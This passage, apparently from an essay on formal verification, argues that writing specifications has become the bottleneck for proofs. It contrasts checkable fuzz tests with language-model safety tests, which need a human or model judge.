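Dodds's distinction fits this result well. Once the specification existed, the only obstacle to the proof was the amount of work it took, and that later became small. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has now moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of service, but the 123 libraries support their point, since the project took its specifications from tests that people had already written.

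Developers of language models also have large collections of tests, but most of these are harder to turn into theorems. A fuzz test fails according to a rule that a computer can check, whereas in a typical safety test for a chatbot, a person or another language model reads the answer and decides whether it is harmful. Rocq cannot check a proof that an answer is harmless without a formula for "harmful", however easy proofs become to produce. Formulas do exist for requirements such as keeping a password secret or following a fixed output format.
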